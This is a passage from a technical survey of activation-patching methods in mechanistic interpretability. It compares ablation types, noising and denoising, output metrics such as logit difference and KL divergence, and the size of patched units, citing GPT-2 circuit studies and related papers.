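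The mean also depends on which prompts are included. Head X's mean over clean prompts alone is 6, so mean ablation has no effect. The mean can be a value that the component never produces, as 5 is for head X. Miller and colleagues still regard mean and resample ablation as more principled than zero ablation, because those methods keep activations closer to their usual distribution and zero is not a special value.

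### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues argue that a task is defined by both the prompts and the choice of ablation. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. If the researcher takes it as given that the next word is a name, they recommend mean ablation over IOI-like prompts, because every such prompt calls for a name and the average preserves that information.

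Their clearest evidence comes from a model built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly what the transformer computes. At each position, this model outputs the proportion of previous characters that are "x". It uses the edge from the input to the attention head in its second layer only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge becomes necessary.

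Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three search algorithms that all used or approximated resample ablation. Their reference circuit included the edge, which is correct for zero ablation, and none of the algorithms fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes, then compared the output of all three with the edges that resampling requires. All three recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in one that reverses a sequence.

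For the compiled models, then, different ablations give reliable answers to different questions. One can predict which edge will change status and what information accounts for the change. That is a demanding standard, and results on GPT-2 small have not met it. Miller and colleagues show that the IOI circuit's score varies with the type of ablation, but they do not trace the variation to particular information that one ablation removes and another keeps. Some of the variation surely has another cause, since the score also rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and averaging over more prompts does not change the task being studied.

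Zero ablation also seems less suited to finding the name-producing mechanism than they suggest. It removes everything that is constant across the prompts, including whatever later layers need to work normally on any text, so a component could score highly for reasons unrelated to names. Resampling from sentences whose next word is not a name would be cleaner, because the contrast would define what the experimenter is looking for.

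### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, treat more of the variation as measurement error. They start from a single question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without a given component? They require the replacement value to be independent of the prompt, so that it carries no information about the input. Zeros, means and activations from an unrelated prompt all meet this requirement. Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

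a* = the value of a that minimises the average of KL(M(x) ‖ M(x, a)) over prompts x.

Here M(x) is the intact model's output distribution and M(x, a) is its output when the component's activation is set to a. Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. They measure the component's importance by its loss gap, which is the average KL divergence that remains.

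The argument for taking the minimum is that overwriting an activation can hurt the model in two ways. In deletion, the model loses information it would have used. In spoofing, the replacement supplies misleading information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state it never entered in training. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information simply disappeared, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead writes in the activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the difference is entirely due to spoofing.

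No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Any excess over the optimal constant's loss gap therefore comes from spoofing. Mean ablation would be optimal if the output depended linearly on the activation and the loss were squared error, but transformers are far from linear.

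Li and Janson measured the loss gap of every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. They distinguish unmatched resampling, which takes the replacement activation from any other IOI prompt, from matched resampling, which takes it from the same sentence with different, unrelated names. They regard matched resampling as the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because the two sentences share most of their words and the replacement is less likely to confuse the model. The table compares the other rankings with the one from matched resampling.

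| Ablation | Rank correlation with matched resampling | Average loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Unmatched resampling | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Matched resampling | 1 | 0.0296 |

Zero ablation gives the most different ranking, and optimal ablation the most similar. For the median component, the optimal loss gap is 11% of the gap under zero ablation, 33% of the gap under mean ablation and 89% of the gap under matched resampling. In the table, however, the average gap under matched resampling is more than eight times the optimal one. The median and average can differ this much if the two methods nearly agree on most components but differ greatly on a few with large effects. Two methods can therefore have a high rank correlation and still disagree greatly about how much the most important components matter.

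Unmatched resampling has a weakness on IOI because the prompts come from several templates, so a replacement activation may come from a position that holds a completely different word. Li and Janson found that unmatched resampling did relatively little damage on the Greater-Than task, where all prompts share one template.

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a tuned constant instead of adding Gaussian noise. They then restored attention layers at the final token, five at a time, and measured the share of the lost probability this recovered. Layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant, while no group of five recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher with the constant partly because they tuned a separate constant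 for each set of restored layers to maximise recovery. The low values in the middle layers are more informative, since the same tuning found no constant that made those layers recover much.

Optimal ablation still leaves some spoofing when no constant is neutral. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the tuned constant may bring out mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small show that spare mechanisms can exist for at least a simple task. A small optimal loss gap therefore shows that the model could do the task without the component, but not that it normally does. The constant also removes all input-specific information at once, so it can't separate a position signal from an identity signal, whereas a well-chosen pair of prompts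 can.

Li and Janson's main argument for their method is that a tuned constant works without the word-for-word counterpart that matched resampling needs, and many behaviours don't allow such a counterpart. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" adds one word to "Paris is a city in the country of", which shifts every later word by one position.

Li and Janson seem to contradict Miller and colleagues about what zero ablation measures, but the disagreement mostly disappears once the experimenter specifies the range of text. For head X, Li and Janson would attribute the extra effect of removing the constant 5 to spoofing, because a constant carries no information about which IOI prompt the model is reading. Miller and colleagues would attribute it to a larger task. Suppose head X adds 5 on average in IOI prompts but nothing in the rest of a large sample of ordinary text. Across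 that sample, the 5 does carry information, because it distinguishes places that need a name from places that don't. If IOI prompts are rare in the sample, head X's mean is close to 0, and mean ablation on a clean prompt has an effect of almost 6, like zero ablation. An experimenter can therefore study the larger task by taking the mean over a wider set of prompts, without using zeros.

### Certifying a circuit against a range of values

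The methods above test a circuit with particular replacement values, and slightly different values might give a different result. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead choose a few reference images and a continuous region of possible inputs. They then prove that the circuit's output on each reference image stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output, whichever input from the region supplies the activations outside the circuit.

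To check this, they link two copies of the network. One copy processes any input from the region and passes its activations to the non-circuit parts of the other copy, which processes the reference image. A verification program then tries to prove a limit on how far the output can move. The search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small vision networks. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits they found with zero ablation met the standard, as did 33% to 63% of those they found with mean ablation. The certified circuits were about the same size, and all met the standard by construction. At least in these networks, a circuit that works with one replacement value often fails with another from the chosen region.

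The networks had only 8 to 72 components, compared with 156 attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. Certifying a circuit took about three minutes on average in the smallest network and 90 minutes in the largest, while the ordinary searches took less than a second. In the largest network, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components, so they did little to locate the computation. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The experimenter also still has to choose the region of inputs, so a proof protects against an unlucky replacement value but does not determine which task the circuit should perform.

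### Noising and denoising

Zero, mean and optimal ablation all damage a clean run, so they resemble noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and can identify different components, even with the same prompts and metric. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why.

Suppose components A and B feed component C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. With an AND gate, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one input is 1. The experimenter patches A alone:

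| Gate | Patch | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | 0 | 1 | 0 | The clean behaviour breaks |
| AND | Denoising | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes |
| OR | Noising | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes |
| OR | Denoising | 1 | 0 | 1 | The clean behaviour returns |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C always has an effect. For the AND gate, noising finds all three components but denoising finds only C. For the OR gate, denoising finds all three but noising finds only C.

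If noising component A breaks the behaviour, A's clean activation is necessary when everything else is clean. If denoising A restores the behaviour, A's clean activation is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. Neither result implies the other, and a null result does not show that A is irrelevant. Under noising, another component B may compensate for the loss of A, and under denoising, A may have no effect unless B's activation is also clean.

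A component can be sufficient in this sense and still depend on others. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output from the clean run. Denoising the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary, so an experimenter who relied on denoising would miss three of the four components.

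Denoising has a similar problem when used to test a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues note that restoring the circuit's activations in a corrupted run lets the clean signal leave the circuit and reach the output through other edges. The circuit's measured effect then includes contributions from outside it. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run prevents this, because the clean signal can then travel only through the circuit.

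Real transformers contain rough versions of both gates. A later head that depends on an earlier one can act like an AND gate, and redundant heads can act like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads, such as the backup name movers, to OR gates. They add that backups usually compensate only partly for a disabled head, citing earlier work in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. That would leave about 30% of the original effect visible.

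Backup heads can be harder to find. Both inputs to a simple OR gate are active on the clean prompt, but a pure backup head would become active only when the main head fails. Noising it in a clean run would change nothing because it wasn't contributing, and denoising it would change nothing because the activation saved from the clean run is an inactive one. Patching one component at a time therefore can't find such a head in either direction. A systematic search would take a lot of compute, since GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLP layers, and searching pairs may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by disabling a group of three.

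## Logit difference, probability and other measures of effect

After a patch, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Experimenters have to reduce these scores to one number, and how they do this can make a component look important or irrelevant, even when the prompts, the patch and its direction stay the same.

In the table below, z(t) is the logit of token t, r is the right answer and r′ is a chosen wrong answer. The sums run over the whole vocabulary.

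| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | LD = z(r) − z(r′) | All other tokens, and any change that moves both answers equally |
| Probability | P(r) = exp z(r) / Σ exp z(t) | How the other tokens share the remaining probability |
| Log probability | log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp z(t) | The same |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | Which tokens changed, and whether they matter for the behaviour |
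| Top-k accuracy | Share of prompts on which r is among the k highest logits | Any change that does not move r into or out of the top k |

For most of these measures, the patching effect in a denoising experiment is the value in the patched run minus the value in the corrupted run. For KL divergence, it is the corrupted value minus the patched value, so that a positive effect means the patch brought the output closer to the clean one.

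### Equal changes in logits, unequal changes in probability

Suppose the model can output only r or r′. The softmax then simplifies to

P(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD)),

which is the logistic function of the logit difference. Its curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, with a slope of P(r) · (1 − P(r)). The table shows what happens when a component adds or subtracts 1 logit from different starting points.

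| LD before | LD after | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.231 | +0.380 | Goes from a tie to r |
| 4 | 5 | +0.011 | +0.011 | Stays r |
| −4 | −3 | +0.029 | +0.970 | Stays r′ |
| −4 | −5 | −0.011 | −0.989 | Stays r′ |

The same contribution changes the probability about 20 times as much at a logit difference of 0 as at 4. The last two rows matter most for denoising, which starts from a corrupted run where the wrong answer usually has the higher logit. There, a component that raises the logit difference by 1 appears 2.6 times as important as one that lowers it by 1, because the probability of the right answer is already too low to fall much further.

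Log probability treats the last two rows almost equally but flattens out once the right answer is likely, so it suits denoising better than noising, which starts from a run where the model is already confident. KL divergence behaves much like log probability when the clean run is confident. If the clean logit difference is 4, the last two rows have KL effects of +0.95 and −0.97.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the more natural unit because, apart from a rescaling step before the final matrix, whatever a component writes to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 contributes 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its contribution to the probability depends on all of them. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

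They illustrate this with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they move the patch through the layers, the rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last few competitors. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and levels off after layer 18, although the logit difference increases only modestly around layer 17. An experimenter looking for the decisive layer would therefore pick a different one depending on the metric, even though there may not be a single decisive layer.

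### A head that raises every name

With more than two possible answers, the probability can change while the logit difference stays the same. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 3, "John" has a logit of 0, and all the tokens that are not names together contribute e³, or about 20, to the softmax's denominator. Ignoring other names, the probability of "Mary" is 0.49. If a head adds 1 to the logit of every name, the probability rises to 0.71 but the logit difference is still 3.

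Zhang and Nanda count this in favour of the logit difference, since such a head matters to the model but doesn't help it choose between the two names. They are right if the behaviour under study is the choice of name. If the behaviour is completing the sentence with "Mary", the head contributes to it, but the logit difference doesn't show this. The choice of metric matters here only if the corrupted prompt changes the head's output.

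### How the metric changed results in GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda compared three of these metrics on the IOI task, patching one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. The table lists the heads they detected with two kinds of token replacement, using the same two-standard-deviation rule as before.

| Metric | Second "John" replaced: helpful heads | Harmful heads | First two names replaced: helpful heads | Harmful heads |
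|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | None |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

When they replaced the second "John", the metrics differed on only one head, the negative name mover 11.10. The average probability of the right name in the corrupted run was 0.03. Since a probability can't be negative, no patch could have an average effect below about −0.03, and the threshold for detection was −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed the threshold even though it removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability. Under Gaussian noise, the corrupted probability was 0.13, so it could fall further, and the probability metric detected both negative heads.

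The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither negative head using probability, but could still detect them using the logit difference. This failure isn't specific to GPT-2 small. Probability can't fall below zero, so when the corruption drives the right answer's probability close to zero, an experimenter who measures probability can't find components that lower it further.

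KL divergence has no such floor, but it also detected neither negative head when the first two names were replaced. This may be partly due to the detection rule, since a few large positive effects increase the standard deviation and so raise the threshold that other effects must reach.

On two other tasks, probability gave the shortest list of heads. For Greater-Than, the logit difference detected five heads under token replacement, and probability missed two of them, 6.9 and 10.4. For Python docstrings, probability detected only the two copying heads, 3.0 and 3.6. The logit difference also detected heads 2.3 and 3.5 at the same position and three first-layer heads at an earlier one. A shorter list is easier to interpret, but it may omit heads that contribute moderately, because their contributions can have little effect on probability where the logistic curve is flat.

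The metric also affected a claim about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng and colleagues had used probability when they located factual recall at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time, and added up the effects over layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

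| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect when the effect is measured by probability. With logit difference, its effect is the largest by only a small margin under replacement, and is not the largest under noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency when patching other numbers of adjacent layers and in GPT-J.

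The logistic curve could produce such a gap. The average logit difference on these prompts was 6.85, and because each prompt also served as the corrupted version of its partner, the corrupted runs under replacement started at −6.85 on average. If there were only two possible answers, a patch that added 6 logits from there would raise the probability of the correct answer about 15 times as much as one that added 3, so a twofold advantage for the last token in logit difference would look like near-total dominance in probability. The middle tokens therefore seem to matter more than the original method suggested, though the last token remains important.

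A metric can exaggerate peaks even more by dividing by a small probability. In their work on arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had averaged two relative changes:

½ · [(P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′)].

Zhang and Nanda applied this metric to the MLP layers of GPT-J and found an extremely sharp peak under token replacement. The metric's first term measures relative change in probability, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts ten times as much as a rise from 0.2 to 0.4. This term usually dominated because the corrupted model gave the right answer almost no probability.

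### When the logit difference misleads

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. It is continuous, roughly linear in what each component contributes, and specific to the choice the experimenter wants to study. Its weakness, which log probability doesn't share, is that it can rise because the model gets worse at the wrong answer.

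Suppose the corrupted model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.03, for a logit difference of −3. A patch then damages the model, and both probabilities drop to 0.001. "Mary" is now 30 times less likely than before, but the logit difference has risen to 0, which looks like substantial progress towards the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this particularly worrying in denoising, because the corrupted model starts out confident in the wrong answer and almost any damage reduces that confidence. They advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

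The result also depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks. If the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one is about a temple in Kyoto, the natural comparison is "Paris" against "Kyoto", but a patch that makes the model answer "London" may leave that difference unchanged. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses ten possible answers, which are verbal levels of confidence such as "Highly likely", so it subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternatives from the logit of the model's original answer. This avoids an arbitrary choice of wrong answer but treats a neighbouring level of confidence the same as a distant one. The study also reports how often the top token changes, which recovers some of the information lost in the average.

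Tasks with many right answers need a different extension. For Greater-Than, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all later years and subtracted those of all earlier years. The two sets usually differ in size. After "1745 to 17", there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones. A component that raises every two-digit ending by 1 logit therefore raises this metric by 9, even though it doesn't favour later years. Averaging the logits within each set would fix this.

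*Beyond Patching* (2026) instead uses the total probability of the admissible endings minus that of the others. For tasks with one right answer, it also reports a probability difference, P(r) − P(r′), alongside the logit difference, on the grounds that the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. With only two possible answers, however, the probability difference equals 2P(r) − 1, so it flattens out where probability does, and it makes prompts comparable partly by compressing the large differences between them.

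### KL divergence and using several metrics

KL divergence is the better choice when the behaviour has no single right token, or when the experimenter wants to know if a patch restores the whole output. If a patch leaves "Mary" 3 logits ahead of "John" but makes the model continue with "the", the logit difference stays the same while KL divergence changes substantially. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that KL divergence is also affected by variation unrelated to the task.

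KL divergence can also be the only practical option. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines a transformer variant with several parallel residual streams that could recall few of the facts in a standard dataset. Only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed the check that the model could recall the answer, which made accuracy-based measures unstable. KL divergence still allowed a comparison of the streams. But with so few recalled facts, the comparison shows which streams influence the model's predictions, not which ones retrieve correct facts.

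Rounding errors can make KL divergence unusable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL divergences for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits should avoid this. The study's main results use the logit difference where the right and wrong answers are single tokens and the probability difference elsewhere. Its experiments with KL divergence led to no qualitatively different conclusions.

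Metrics can agree even when one doesn't use the model's output. *Weight Patching* (2026) measures how closely an internal activation matches a reference vector and compares the resulting rankings with those from KL divergence. The same heads and neurons rank as influential under both metrics. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest internal metrics for narrower questions. For example, an experimenter who wants to know what influences a name mover head can measure how much the head attends to "Mary".

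Computing extra metrics takes little work once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many and examining where they differ. The logit difference and the log probability of the right answer are useful together. If both rise, the patch has probably helped the right answer. If only the logit difference rises, the competing answer's logit has probably fallen. If only the log probability rises, the patch may have raised the logits of a whole category of tokens, such as names. Accuracy is more useful for confirming a finished circuit, by checking whether the model still gets the answer right. In a search, it can miss every component that contributes to the answer but doesn't change it alone.

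### Answers longer than one token

All the experiments above measure effects on the prediction of the next token. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, noted that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability used tasks with single-token answers. Measuring only the first token of a longer answer can miss the effect entirely. If a model splits numbers into digits, 125 and 137 begin with the same token, so the first-token logit difference between them is always zero.

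*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how vision-language models read values from bar charts, scores complete answers instead. The score of an answer a with tokens a₁ to a_T is

S(a) = Σ log P(a_t | prompt, a₁ … a_{t−1}).

To compute an answer's score, the experimenter uses teacher forcing, which means feeding in the answer's earlier tokens at each step regardless of what the model would have generated. The metric is the original answer's score minus the counterfactual answer's score, normalised in the same way as the logit difference. For one-token answers it equals the logit difference, because the softmax denominators cancel. For longer answers they cancel only up to and including the first token at which the two answers differ. After that, the model's input differs between the two answers, so a component that changes the model's general confidence can affect the metric without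 favouring either answer.

Sums also grow with length. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which measures the influence of input tokens rather than model components, averages the log probabilities over the generated text and exponentiates the result. Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable but can make a large effect on one decisive word look small. If a change makes one word in a 100-token answer 100 times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged, this measure falls by only about 4.5%.

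Sun extends KL divergence to several tokens in two ways. Next-token patching adds up the divergences at each position, assuming that the model has produced the expected answer so far. Joint-token patching compares the distributions over whole sequences. For two tokens it is

KL(P(t₁) ‖ P′(t₁)) + average over t₁ of KL(P(t₂ | t₁) ‖ P′(t₂ | t₁)),

where P′ is the patched model's distribution and the intact model's own probabilities weight the average. This covers continuations other than the expected one, but the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so the experimenter has to approximate. Sun used the next-token version to study addition in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. That version can't register a patch whose main effect is on what the model does after departing from the expected answer.

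Open-ended text often has no right answer. In such cases, Sun uses the model's own response as the reference and replaces it with padding tokens in the corrupted run. Sun then measures a patch's effect against a baseline in which the model has generated nothing.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead compare two long responses. They ask a model the same question with an instruction to answer in prose and with one to answer in verse, and save both responses. They then patch one attention head at a time from the verse run into the prose run and compute

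log P(verse response) − log P(prose response),

with both probabilities taken from the patched model given the prose prompt. They argue that a single word can stand in for some behaviours, such as a refusal that begins "As an AI", but not for style or flattery, which are spread over many words. Having people or another model judge every patched output would be expensive and subjective.

They tested the resulting rankings by steering, which means altering the activations of the top-ranked heads to change what the model writes. In Qwen-14B, one steering method induced refusals with an average success of 0.46 using these heads, 0.20 using heads chosen by linear probes and 0.25 using random heads. For verse, a different steering method averaged 0.45 with the probes' heads and 0.20 with the heads ranked by the metric. These averages include settings that steer half of the heads, where the ranking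 matters less, or all of them, where it doesn't matter. The refusal result supports the metric, but the verse result suggests that the best ranking depends on the behaviour and the steering method. A head also scores well on the metric for making one particular poem more likely, so a head that led the model to write a different poem could score poorly.

Researchers can also let the patched model write freely and check only its final answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this for chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before answering. It counts a patch as successful if the final answer exactly matches the correct one. One of its measures is the share of problems for which at least one patch succeeds when every token of the reasoning is tried at half the model's layers. With 100 tokens and 16 layers, that allows 1,600 attempts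 per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, about 80% of problems would have at least one successful patch. The study also reports the share of all patches that succeed, which does not grow with the number of attempts.

A metric that discards negative effects biases the average over repeated attempts upward. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures how far the answer's log probability drops when activations from a run without a chain of thought replace those at the reasoning tokens, and records any increase as zero. Two patches with effects of +1 and −1 would then average 0.5 instead of 0, so random variation alone can look like dependence on the reasoning. The study also patches randomly chosen other tokens for comparison, which removes some of this bias if those effects vary about as much. No comparison can still recover the cases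 in which replacing the reasoning made the answer more likely.

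## The size of the unit that is patched

A patch can cover several layers at once, a single attention head, one connection between two heads, or one direction within an activation. Denoising opens routes for clean information and noising closes them, so the size of the unit determines which routes open or close together and what researchers can conclude from an effect.

| Unit | What the patch changes | What an effect shows |
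|---|---|---|
| Window of layers | The outputs of several adjacent layers and everything downstream | The layers matter together, though perhaps none matters alone |
| One layer | The output of one attention or MLP layer and everything downstream | Something in that layer matters |
| Head | One head's output and everything downstream | The head matters, by one or more routes |
| Edge | One receiver's input from one sender, and everything downstream of the receiver | The receiver uses what the sender writes |
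| Path | One complete chain from input to output | That chain affects the output |
| Token position | Any of the above, at one position only | The unit matters at that position |
| Direction | One part of an activation, and everything that reads that part | Changing that part can change the output |

### Windows of layers

When Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate factual recall in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, they restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time. With a window of five, the value plotted at layer 15 is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 17 together.

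Zhang and Nanda tested how much the peak depends on this. They restored each MLP layer separately at the last subject token, then added up the single-layer effects within each window. With Gaussian noise and probability, the settings Meng and colleagues had used, joint patching gave a much higher peak than the sum:

| Layers in the window | Peak from joint patching, relative to the summed effects |
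|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across the other combinations of window size, metric and corruption method, patching the layers in a window together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than summing their single-layer effects.

One might expect the sum to be higher, because it can count the same contribution twice. Restoring layer 14 alone also partly restores layer 15, which receives layer 14's output, so adding the effect of restoring layer 15 counts part of that layer's contribution again.

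Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes for the excess. First, corrupted information from neighbouring layers may counteract the effect of restoring a single layer. The layers just after it still read a partly corrupted residual stream and write corrupted outputs, which joint patching overwrites. Second, several layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, such as greatly raising the logit of the right answer. They present both as speculation, and comparing the peaks can't distinguish between them.

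The probability metric could also contribute to the excess. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the corrupted logit difference is −4, and restoring each of five layers adds 1 to it. Restoring any one layer alone raises the probability of the right answer by 0.029, and the five separate effects sum to 0.147. Restoring all five together raises it by 0.713, almost five times as much, even though their effects on the logit difference add up. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda also typically found an excess when they measured the logit difference.

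A peak at layer 15 in a plot of windows therefore shows that restoring a group of layers around layer 15 helps to bring the answer back, not that the model retrieves the fact at layer 15. If the layers work together, the peak reflects a real effect that single-layer patching would miss. But if the window mainly blocks corrupted information, the plot exaggerates how concentrated the computation is. The width of the peak is also hard to interpret, since one important layer raises the value of every window that contains it. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

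### Nodes, edges and paths

Node patching overwrites the output of a whole layer or head. Miller and colleagues describe it as the least specific kind of intervention because it affects many causal paths at once and may have unintended side effects.

A made-up circuit shows one consequence. On the clean prompt, head A raises the logit difference by 1 directly. Head B reads A's output and raises the logit difference by 1 directly and by another 1 through a later head, D. Head C also reads A's output, but lowers the logit difference by 3. The experimenter patches corrupted activations into the clean run:

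| What the experimenter patches | Routes that the patch closes | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | All four routes from A | 0 |
| Edge from A to the output | The direct route | −1 |
| Edge from A to B | The routes through B, with and without D | −2 |
| Edge from A to C | The route through C | +3 |
| Path from A through B and D to the output | That route only | −1 |

Under node patching, head A appears to do nothing because its helpful and harmful effects cancel. Edge patching shows both effects, but it still combines the two routes through B, because B's output changes for every component that reads it. Only path patching separates these routes. The IOI circuit also contains heads with opposing effects, so some such cancellation is plausible in a real model.

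Miller and colleagues give an attention head's query, key and value inputs separate edges, so a patch can change where the head attends without changing what it copies, or the reverse. The usual count of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small includes this separation and would otherwise be 11,611.

There are far more complete paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer, so the model's 12 layers allow 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) paths, even before separating token positions. Wang and colleagues could use path patching on the IOI task only because they worked backwards from the output and followed the strongest connections.

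### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The same choice arises when testing a finished circuit. In edge-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps only the edges in the circuit and overwrites all the others. In source-level evaluation, the experimenter keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Source-level evaluation is easier to pass because information can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

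In the graph that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a first-layer head has 392 outgoing edges. If the search keeps only one of them, source-level evaluation also leaves the other 391 intact.

The study compared the two tests on five Pythia models, using a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. It used ACDC to extract circuits from prompts that differed in how common their words were, then kept the edges shared by all the word-frequency conditions. Across the models, this shared core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

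The 85-point gap applies to this shared core, which is only part of a circuit, and not to the circuits that ACDC found. Those circuits already had average edge-level accuracies between 0.88 and 0.96 in the four larger models, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The result mainly shows that source-level evaluation can make a very incomplete set of edges look almost sufficient. In the largest model, the core recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy when evaluated at edge level.

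*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends edge-level accuracy as the main measure and treats source-level accuracy as an upper bound. This makes sense when the claim is about how components connect. If the claim is only that certain heads are sufficient, keeping all their outgoing edges is a fair test. It is a problem, however, to describe a circuit by its edges but test it by its components. Miller and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

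### Token positions

A component can do different things at different positions in the prompt. In the IOI circuit, for example, a duplicate token head matters at the second "John", while a name mover matters at the final token. Wang and colleagues accounted for this when they built the circuit by hand, but automatic methods such as ACDC and EAP usually keep or remove each edge at all positions together.

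Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that this can cause. The made-up scores below illustrate both:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Edge X has the strongest effect at any single position, but its positive and negative scores nearly cancel when summed across positions, so it ranks last. Edge Y has only a weak effect at each position, but it ranks first because those effects add up. The search would then leave out X, which matters, and might include Y ahead of Z.

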